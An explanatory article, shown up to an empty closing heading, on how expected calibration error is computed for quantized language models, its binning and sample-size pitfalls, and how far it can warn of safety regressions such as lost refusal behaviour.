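# Expected calibration error for quantized language models, and how far it can warn of safety regressions

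## Background: quantized models, calibrated confidence and safety regressions

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence in its answers departs from how often those answers are right. Researchers often report it for quantized language models, which are copies whose weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, are rounded to fewer bits so that the copy runs on cheaper hardware. They treat a low or unchanged ECE as a sign that the copy is still reliable.

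A team that wants such a sign has usually tested a language model extensively in its original 16-bit form, on both exam-style questions and harmful requests, and now wants to ship a 4-bit copy that takes about a third of the memory. The copy is strictly a different model, but repeating every test takes time and money, so the team looks for a faster, cheaper check. According to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), developers usually accept a quantized model when its accuracy stays close to the original's. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes the same habit of checking quality metrics first and testing safety directly later, if at all. ECE is an attractive candidate for this check because it needs only questions with known answers and the probabilities that the model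 already computes, and it takes into account confidence as well as correctness.

### Rounding a weight to four bits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with tens of thousands for a 16-bit number, so a 4-bit quantizer must choose 16 values and replace each weight with one of them. One of the simplest schemes is Q4_0, a format of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Q4_0 divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one step size for each block and a whole number from −8 to 7 for each weight (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). To use a weight, the program multiplies its whole number by the block's step size.

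Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.80. Dividing its size by 8 gives a step of 0.10, so the available values run from −0.80 to 0.70 in steps of 0.10. A weight of 0.37 is 3.7 steps from zero, which rounds to 4, so the model computes with 0.40, an error of 0.03. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero. A weight of 0.76 would round to 8 steps, but the maximum is 7, so it becomes 0.70.

The step depends on the largest weight in the block, so one outlier can make the rounding much coarser for the other weights. If that largest weight had been −4.0, the step would have been 0.50, 0.37 would have been rounded to 0.50, and everything between −0.25 and 0.25 would have been rounded to zero. This is why quantizers work in small blocks, each with its own step. Away from the ends of the grid, Kurt treats the rounding error as spread evenly over half a step either way, which gives it a variance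 of step²/12. Each extra bit halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

### The quantizers by name

The methods that matter here all work on a finished model, without retraining it. Plain rounding to the nearest grid value is the baseline.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, improved on rounding each weight separately by accounting for how rounding changes each layer's output. If W is the layer's weight matrix and X its inputs on some sample texts, GPTQ looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make the squared difference between WX and ŴX small. After rounding one weight, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the error as it can.

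AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) keeps simple rounding but protects the weights that matter most. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) identify these weights from the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads a text. Roughly 1% of weight channels are multiplied by especially large activations. AWQ scales up important channels before rounding and shrinks the matching inputs by the same factor. In the block above, doubling 0.37 gives 0.74, which rounds to 0.70. Halving that gives 0.35, so the error is 0.02 instead of 0.03.

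NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) spaces its 16 values unevenly. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) bases the values on the quantiles of a normal distribution, which puts them close together near zero and further apart towards the ends. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale, and the model converts the weights back to 16 bits to compute with them.

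LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that a few activation dimensions carry values far larger than the rest, and the method keeps those (about 0.1% of the total) in 16 bits. It cuts memory use by about half. NF4 and LLM.int8() are common in research because they are convenient: they are the quantized loading options built into Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library.

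GGUF, finally, is a file format, the one llama.cpp reads, and it comes in a ladder of levels. The digit in a level's name is the nominal number of bits. A "K" marks newer formats that group weights into super-blocks of 256 with several scales inside each, and the suffixes S, M and L stand for small, medium and large variants of one level. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists what the levels cost for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta:

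| Level | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| F16 (not quantized) | 16.00 | 14.96 |

The actual number of bits per weight exceeds the nominal number because the scales also take up space and the K formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. "4-bit" therefore refers to a family of formats. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can have quite different rounding errors, so a finding about GPTQ does not necessarily apply to Q4_K_M.

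### Calibrated confidence

One day's weather can't show whether a forecast of "70% chance of rain" was right. To check the forecaster, we can collect all the days with a 70% forecast and count how many were wet. The forecasts are calibrated if about 70% of those days were wet and the same holds for every other percentage the forecaster uses.

Real forecasts can be well calibrated in one range and poorly calibrated in another. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were well calibrated, but forecasts below 0.3 or above 0.9 were not.

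Calibration is different from accuracy and from usefulness. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) gives the example of two weathermen forecasting over 100 days, 50 of which are rainy. Weatherman A forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. Weatherman B forecasts 100% on the 50 days when it rains and 0% on the other 50. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Calibeating* (2022) explains the difference by sorting days into bins according to the forecast. Each of B's two bins holds only one kind of weather, while A's single bin is an even mixture. A lacks discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) warns against making calibration the only criterion of a good prediction, because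 a forecaster who always repeats the long-run average would meet it while giving people nothing to base their plans on.

A language model's confidence is a forecast of whether its own answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, the model scores each option, and its confidence is a number between 0 and 1 computed from those scores for the option it picks. The model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and has confidence 0.6 on all of them, while another is right on 90% and has confidence 0.99 on all of them. The first is calibrated and the second is overconfident by nine percentage points, but most users would still prefer the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps between confidence and accuracy over the whole range of confidence, and does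 not measure anything else about the two models.

### The other "calibration"

Papers on quantization also use "calibration" in a sense unrelated to confidence. GPTQ needs sample texts to determine what inputs each layer receives, and Frantar and colleagues call these texts "calibration data". They used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) each from C4, a collection of crawled web pages, with no questions or correct answers attached. AWQ uses a small set of such texts to measure the average size of activations. GGUF quantizers can also use calibration data. The documentation of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, suggests using it to compute an "importance matrix", which identifies the weights that the quantizer should preserve more carefully.

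The two senses of "calibration" are easy to confuse because both can appear within a few paragraphs. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) quantize models with 128 C4 samples and then measure the calibration error of the result. When Lin and colleagues write that GPTQ may overfit its calibration set, they mean that the rounding may suit the sample texts better than other texts, not that the model is overconfident. Calling the sample texts "quantization data" is clearer and reserves "calibration" for its forecasting sense.

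### What counts as a safety regression

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and to avoid repeating falsehoods or relying on stereotypes. A safety regression is a loss of such behaviour after a change to the model. Kadadekar's tests, which give a fair idea of the range, cover refusal of plainly harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around the refusal training). They also include TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and BBQ, which asks questions about people where a stereotype suggests the wrong answer.

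Refusal gets the most attention, but a model that stops refusing harmful requests does not necessarily start helping with them. A damaged model asked for a phishing email may produce useless, rambling text, which is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance. Abbas and colleagues therefore estimate the rates of refusal and harmful compliance separately. They also track over-refusal, the rejection of innocent requests that merely sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts but be worthless.

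A person or program then has to decide whether each response is a refusal. The simplest method is a keyword list. The baseline version that Abbas and colleagues examine searches the first 200 characters of a response for any of 30 stock phrases. This is fast and repeatable, but it misses refusals written with curly apostrophes when the list uses straight ones, and refusals that come after a long preamble.

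Classifier models read the whole response. Meta's Llama Guard labels it safe or unsafe, while WildGuard labels refusal and harmfulness separately. Kadadekar instead uses a general chat model as the judge and has a second one relabel some of the responses as a check. Researchers test all of these methods against human labels, usually on only a sample because human labelling is slow and expensive. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled the same 100 responses, seeing only the prompt and the response, and their disagreements were then resolved.

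No instrument is perfect, and for comparisons before and after quantization the kind of error matters more than its size. Abbas and colleagues set this out with a short formula. Let π be the true share of refusals, s the share of real refusals that the instrument catches, and c the share of non-refusals that it correctly leaves alone. The measured refusal rate is then

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If s and c are the same for the original and the copy, and the instrument is better than chance, the measured change may be too small but will be in the right direction. If they differ, the instrument can show a change when there is none. Suppose both models truly refuse 80% of harmful requests and the keyword list never flags a non-refusal. Suppose also that it catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently. The measured rate then drops from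 72% to 64%, which looks like an eight-point safety regression even though the true refusal rate is the same.

### Two claims about ECE

Reports that include a quantized model's expected calibration error (ECE) tend to conflate two claims. The first is that ECE measures how reliable the model's answers are, meaning how far its confidence can be taken at face value. Proskurina and colleagues use calibration error this way to compare models before and after GPTQ. Judging this claim requires knowing how ECE is computed, how much data it needs, and where the confidence values come from.

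The other claim, that a change in ECE predicts a change in safety, is much stronger. ECE is typically measured on questions about school science or everyday physics, with no harmful requests, so the claim assumes that damage to calibration on those questions accompanies damage to safety. Kadadekar sets out requirements for using text-quality metrics in place of safety tests, and they apply equally well to ECE. The relationship must hold across model families and quantization methods, and the substitute metric must not lead a team to approve copies that have become less safe. Kadadekar uses the term "hidden-danger rows" for pairs of model and quantizer in which text quality stays within 2 percentage points of the original while refusal falls by at least 10. A team that checks only quality would ship those copies. ECE would be a useful warning if it changed for them but not for the harmless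 ones.

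## How expected calibration error is computed

ECE reduces a list of answers, each with a confidence and a mark for right or wrong, to a single number. Its ideal form is an average over every question the model might face:

ECE = E[ |P(correct | confidence) − confidence| ]

P(correct | confidence) is the share of right answers among all those with a given confidence. The absolute value bars drop the sign of the gap between that share and the confidence. E averages over the confidences the model produces, so common levels count for more than rare ones.

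No finite test can supply that average directly. Confidence is a continuous number, so 1,000 questions may produce 1,000 different confidences with one answer at each, and a single answer is simply right or wrong. The usual solution is to pool answers of similar confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and calculate

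ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers in the test, Bₘ is the set of answers whose confidence falls in bin m, and |Bₘ| is the size of that set. The accuracy acc(Bₘ) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The sum Σₘ runs over all the bins and weights each one by |Bₘ| / n, its share of the answers. With M = 10 bins, for example, the eighth bin takes confidences above 0.7 and up to 0.8.

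With many answers and narrow bins, the sum comes close to the ideal average. On a real test, it is a biased estimate of that average, and Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the first "E" in ECE as "estimated".

### Where the formula came from

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, credit the idea behind expected calibration error to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) brought the binned version to machine learning in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins. They repeated the definition in their 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which later work usually cites.

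They worked with classifiers that answered yes-or-no questions, and binned the probability of "yes". A forecast of a 20% chance of rain would go into a low bin, and they would compare the forecasts in that bin with how often it rained. Guo and colleagues worked with classifiers that choose among many categories, so they binned only the probability of the chosen category and compared it with accuracy. In their version, the same forecast becomes the answer "dry" with confidence 0.8. Papers on language models generally use this version.

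As a result, ECE leaves out the probabilities a model gives to the options it did not choose. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) argue that these probabilities can matter too, for instance to a physician who wants to know how likely the second or third diagnosis is.

Both groups started from the reliability diagram, a chart of accuracy against confidence. Each bin is a point or a bar, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. In a hypothetical curve that Naeini and colleagues draw, events forecast at 0.5 happen about 57% of the time, so the curve passes above the diagonal and the forecasts are too low. A bar below the diagonal means overconfidence. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds,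 so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

### An example with 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 26 are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
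| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

With one bin for each confidence level, ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. If all 100 answers go into a single bin instead, the average confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so ECE is 0.04, half as large for the same answers.

The reduction comes from errors cancelling. The model is overconfident by 10 points on the 60 answers and underconfident by 5 points on the 40. In separate bins both errors count in full, but in a shared bin the formula averages first and then takes the absolute value, so the underconfidence offsets part of the overconfidence. The same can happen in a narrower bin, such as one from 0.8 to 0.9 when a model is overconfident at 0.81 and underconfident at 0.89. Nixon and colleagues warn that cancellation can bring ECE close to zero for a miscalibrated model, and that it is hard to tell whether a lower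 ECE reflects better calibration or more cancellation.

The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy, which in this example is 0.78 − 0.74 = +0.04. The plus sign indicates overconfidence overall. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, here 0.06 and 0.02. They add up to the ECE of 0.08, and subtracting the second from the first gives the signed gap.

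### Adaptive and maximum calibration error

Neural networks tend to be very confident, so with bins of equal width most answers land in one or two bins at the top of the range. Nixon and colleagues introduced adaptive calibration error (ACE), which moves the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Their formula is

ACE = (1 / KR) × Σₖ Σᵣ |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

where K is the number of categories, R is the number of bins, and r and k pick out one bin for one category. Unlike ECE, this takes in the probability of every category.

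The same binning also works for chosen answers alone. In the example, two equal bins hold 50 answers each, so the lower bin contains the 40 answers with confidence 0.6 and ten of those with confidence 0.9. If eight of those ten are right, the lower bin has average confidence 0.66 and accuracy 0.68, a gap of 0.02. The upper bin still has a gap of 0.10. The adaptive error is the plain average of the two gaps, 0.06, which is a third figure for the same 100 answers.

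Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10. It suits applications where the worst case matters more than the average, but a bin with very few examples can determine its value. In one test by Guo and colleagues, an image classifier had an ECE of 0.54% and an MCE of 72.64% after an adjustment meant to calibrate it. The bin with that gap must have held fewer than 1% of the 10,000 test images, because a larger bin would have raised ECE above 0.54% by itself.

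### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score needs no bins. It gives each answer the value z = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared difference from the confidence c:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c − z)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a right answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The example's score is 0.194. Some papers sum the squared differences over all the options instead of using only the chosen one, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

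Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option. The penalty for an answer is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, whereas the penalty in the Brier formula above is never more than 1 per answer.

Both scores reflect more than calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

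Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping the answers by confidence. The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy of 0.74, and equals 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.74)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.74)² = 0.0054. It is subtracted because separating easy questions from hard ones improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and equals 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The score is therefore 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.1940, as before.

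*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this kind of split from the Brier score to all proper scores, including NLL. ECE does not appear in any of these splits. It uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper score has the absolute gap as its calibration part.

The uncertainty term also serves as a benchmark, since it is the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the average outcome. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if it scores better than this. The model in the example does not, because its Brier score is 0.1940 and the uncertainty term is 0.1924. It can distinguish easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but its poor calibration adds slightly more to its Brier score than this ability subtracts.

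### Calibration without discrimination

Replacing all 100 confidences with 0.74, the model's average accuracy, would reduce ECE from 0.08 to zero, but the new confidences would not help identify the wrong answers. The weatherman's daily 50% forecast had the same flaw. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, warns of this case and therefore reports ECE alongside the Brier score and AUROC.

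AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The table compares the original confidences with the constant and with a proper correction, which lowers 0.9 to 0.8 and raises 0.6 to 0.65.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
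|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| Constant: 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The constant and the correction have the same ECE, but the correction is more useful. With the corrected confidences, a user who can check only 40 answers would check those at 0.65 and find 14 of the 26 mistakes. With the constant, the user would have to pick 40 at random and would expect to find about ten.

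Resolution ignores the direction of the ranking, so it is not quite a substitute for AUROC. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that is always exactly wrong. Its outputs separate the cases perfectly, so its resolution is as high as possible, but it ranks the cases in reverse order.

### Direction, cost and topic

Suppose a full-precision model is overconfident by 5 points in every bin and its quantized copy is underconfident by 5 points in every bin. Both have an ECE of 0.05, so the change in ECE is zero, even though the signed gap between confidence and accuracy has shifted by 10 points. ECE can also stay the same when a quantized copy starts to favour one answer option regardless of the question, as long as the gaps between confidence and accuracy stay the same size.

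The formula gives every answer equal weight, however harmful a mistake would be. Overconfidence about a medicine's dose counts as much as overconfidence about a film's release year, and underconfidence counts as much as overconfidence. If a user acts on confident answers and checks doubtful ones, underconfidence wastes time on unnecessary checks, while overconfidence leads the user to act on wrong answers.

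Calibration errors on different topics can cancel even in the narrowest bin. For example, a model might take a test that is half history and half medicine, with confidence 0.8 on every question. If it is right on 95% of the history questions and 65% of the medical ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. More bins would not reveal the 15-point error in each subject, because all the answers have the same confidence. Finding these errors requires computing ECE separately for each subject.

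This happens in real language models, and the regions are often large. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such regions without defining them in advance. Their method subtracts the model's confidence on each question from the outcome, which is 1 or 0. It then trains a small network to place questions with similar errors close together, and averages the errors over neighbours. A clearly negative average indicates an overconfident region, and a clearly positive one indicates an underconfident region.

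They first tried the method on artificial data with three clusters of points, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95. They then applied it to 12 language models on four benchmarks (48 model-benchmark pairs) and measured calibration error on held-out questions with a version of ECE that smooths over confidence instead of binning it. In 18 pairs, the error in the worse of the two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

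One of the benchmarks, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies labeled with the one a person preferred, and is already split into helpfulness and harmlessness parts. For Qwen3-8B, the overall diagram showed only moderate miscalibration, but the method found regions with much larger errors in opposite directions. The split between helpfulness and harmlessness did not fully account for these regions, so a team that reports ECE separately for a few obvious categories may still miss large calibration errors.

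Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, because their confidences are more spread out. The 41% figure may not carry over to chat models, but opposite calibration errors can cancel in their ECE too. For example, if rounding made a model more overconfident about medicine and more underconfident about history, a test covering both subjects could show no change in ECE.

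### Optimising ECE or using it as a threshold

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other report does worse on average. The Brier score and NLL are strictly proper. ECE is not, because even with unlimited data, always forecasting the average outcome rate gives an ECE of zero, the same as forecasting the true probabilities.

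On finite data, forecasting the true probabilities can give a higher ECE than forecasting a constant. Hartline and colleagues give an example with T people, each with a different true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Forecasting 0.5 for everyone gives an ECE that shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, while forecasting each person's exact probability gives an ECE of at least 1/3. This is because, without bins, each person forms a separate group, and their outcome of 0 or 1 is at least 1/3 away from their forecast.

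Binning reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove, for ECE and the other calibration measures then in use, that replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. In the example with 100 answers, the average confidence was 0.78, and a model with that confidence on every question would have an ECE of 0.04, half that of the original. Hartline and colleagues also propose a measure without this flaw. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random point, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible splits. Under this measure, no forecast has a lower expected error than the true probabilities.

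Anyone who tunes a model to lower its ECE, or picks the version with the lowest ECE, therefore risks rewarding less informative confidence scores. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reports a severe case in its re-examination of histogram binning, a method that had earlier performed best on a related measure, calibration error calculated category by category. Histogram binning replaces all the probabilities in a bin with the frequency observed there, which erases the differences between them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it cut the calibration part of the Brier score by more than 90%, averaged over seven classifiers, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the full Brier score rose to more than two and a half times its original value.

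Choosing the method with the lowest ECE can select a weaker method, even without any tuning. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods for condensing large collections of decision trees into readable rules. The method with the lowest ECE had an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.72. The paper's own method had an average confidence of 0.91, an accuracy of 0.86 and much better Brier scores. The statistical tests did not establish that the methods differed in ECE.

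A release threshold based on ECE has the same weakness. If a quantized copy could ship whenever its ECE was below 0.05, the original confidences in the table above would fail and the constant 0.74 would pass. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same criticism of ECE but adds that a very high value does indicate inaccurate confidence. A low value is much weaker evidence that a model's confidence is accurate.

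A large rise in ECE does not necessarily mean that the model's answers have changed. Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling, a correction that divides all of a model's scores by one constant. This makes the confidences more or less extreme but leaves the highest-scoring option in first place. On CIFAR-100, it cut one classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any answers. ECE can also rise this way. If rounding only multiplied a model's scores by a constant, the quantized copy's ECE could exceed a warning threshold even though it chose the same option as the original on every question.

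## How bins and sample size change the result

In the earlier example, putting all 100 answers into a single bin halved the ECE. A reported ECE depends on the model, the binning and the number of questions, so a difference in ECE between a full-precision model and its quantized copy can come from any of the three.

Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a wide bin, which makes ECE too low. When a bin has few answers, chance moves its measured accuracy away from the true value, which makes ECE too high. Adding bins reduces the cancellation but increases the effect of chance.

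### What wide bins miss

With unlimited data, binned ECE has no sampling error. Roelofs and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Kumar, Liang and Ma that it then never exceeds the true calibration error. It falls below the true error only when the gap between confidence and accuracy changes sign within a bin, because gaps of opposite sign partly or fully cancel.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a model's confidences range evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. As confidence rises, accuracy alternates between 0.2 above it and 0.2 below it, in 25 cycles. The true average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2, but five bins of equal width would each contain five full cycles, so the gaps would cancel within each bin and ECE would be zero.

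Chatterjee and Barber expect the curves of standard classifiers to be much smoother than this. A smooth curve switches between overconfidence and underconfidence only a few times, so 10 or 15 bins miss little of the calibration error. On a test of a few hundred questions, chance usually affects the result more than binning does.

### The noise floor

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 100 answers with confidence 0.8. The true gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, but the model will rarely get exactly 80 right. The standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. ECE uses the absolute gap, so 76 and 84 right answers both count as a gap of 0.04. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected gap is about 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032.

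More bins of the same kind don't dilute this figure, because ECE is an average of absolute gaps. If every bin holds 100 answers and accuracy is near 0.8 throughout, ECE will be about 0.03 when the true value is zero. This is the noise floor. For n answers spread evenly over M bins, with accuracy p, it is roughly

noise floor ≈ 0.8 × √(M × p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives the floor for an accuracy of 0.8.

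| Answers | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

With 200 answers and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.09. Halving that figure takes four times as many questions. The model's ECE is highest when the answers are spread evenly across the bins. If all 200 fell into one bin, it would be only about 0.02.

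The floor adds most to the measured error of well-calibrated models, and less as the true error grows. In a bin of 100 answers with a true gap of zero, the expected measurement is 0.032. With a true gap of 0.04 it is 0.047, and with a true gap of 0.10 it is still 0.10, because chance almost never reverses the sign of a gap that large.

### Simulations with a known true error

The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulation. They fitted two smooth curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for how often each level of confidence occurs and one for how accuracy rises with confidence. They then generated artificial answers from these curves, which determine the true error. The bias is the difference between this true error and the average error measured over many simulated tests.

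A simulation of a million tests, each with 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, consistently produced a large measured error with 15 bins of equal width. It used the square root of the average squared gap instead of the average absolute gap, so its figures are not directly comparable with the table above, but the pattern is the same.

Every binned estimator in the study had less bias with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins, which ACE also uses, each hold the same number of answers. With equal-width bins, most answers fall in the top bin, and the lower bins hold so few that their measured accuracy is mostly chance. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, where the classifiers' confidences were less skewed.

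Two other estimators did better than standard ECE. The debiased estimator, which comes from earlier work on weather and climate forecasts, estimates how much chance has added to the error in each bin and subtracts it. The sweep estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues introduced, starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. If a bin has higher confidence but lower accuracy than the one before it, that suggests noise, and the sweep goes back to the previous number of bins. The debiased estimator was less biased than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models but more biased for models with realistic calibration errors.

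The sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues argue that this should hold for models trained in the usual way, but quantization happens after training. If rounding made a quantized model's most confident answers often wrong, the sweep would stop at a few wide bins and could miss much of the miscalibration.

The choice of estimator also affected which correction method looked best. For each of the ten classifiers, the researchers compared three ways of correcting its confidences: temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. Choosing with the sweep picked out the best method for seven classifiers, compared with only three for standard ECE, about as many as random guessing would get right.

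In another simulation, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 answers, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

### How many bins to use

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put the trade-off into a formula. For equal-width bins, they prove that the average distance between binned ECE and the true error is at most

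(1 + L) / M + √(2M × ln 2 / n)

L is the steepest rate at which accuracy changes with confidence, and equals 1 for a calibrated model. The first term is the error from wide bins, which shrinks as M grows, and the second is the error from chance, which increases. Their sum is smallest when M grows in proportion to the cube root of n, and the bound then shrinks in proportion to 1 / n^(1/3). With eight times as many questions, the best number of bins only doubles, and the bound halves. The same rule applies to equal-mass bins.

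The formula is more useful for these rates than for its absolute values. With 1,000 answers and L = 1, the bound is lowest at about 23 bins, where it is still 0.27. This worst-case guarantee is far too loose to use as an error bar.

Futami and Fujisawa show that binned ECE can be above or below the true calibration error, even on average, because binning lowers it and chance raises it. A team that wants a cautious figure therefore can't assume that ECE is at least as high as the true error.

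### Evidence from language models

Language models tend to reuse a few values when they state their confidence as a number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for its confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Three values made up 83% of the confidence scores, and the most common, 95, made up 41%.

Dai and Wang report a relative difference in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. But the values they list rise by 24%, from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Changing from ten equal-width bins to ten equal-mass bins lowered ECE from 0.082 to 0.051. The model's answers and confidences were the same in every case.

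Clustering makes the result sensitive to where the bin edges fall. With ten equal-width bins, confidences of 95 and 100 share the top bin, where overconfidence at one value can offset underconfidence at the other. With 20 bins, 95 lies exactly on an edge, so its bin depends on how the software handles edges. With ten equal-mass bins of 100 answers each, about 400 answers with confidence 95 must be split across several bins, and any split is arbitrary. Giving each common value its own bin avoids these problems.

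The ranking of the scales by ECE was more stable than the ECE values. Dai and Wang also tried scales of 0 to 20 and 0 to 50. The 0-to-20 scale had the lowest ECE and the 0-to-100 scale the highest, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins.

In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured how much ECE varies on small tests. DeepSeek-8B chose pronouns in sentences about people's occupations, and an answer counted as right if it matched human judgements of the stereotypical choice. They drew 100 random subsets from 771 sentences at each of several sample sizes. With 50 sentences, the average ECE was 0.263 and its standard deviation 0.038. With 500, these fell to 0.240 and 0.008. The average changed little because the model was so badly miscalibrated that the noise floor had little effect.

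The standard deviation of 0.008 understates how much ECE would vary across new tests, because subsets of 500 drawn from only 771 sentences overlap heavily. The standard correction for this overlap gives about 0.013, so two separate tests of 500 sentences could easily differ by 0.02 in ECE for the same model.

### Confidence intervals for calibration error

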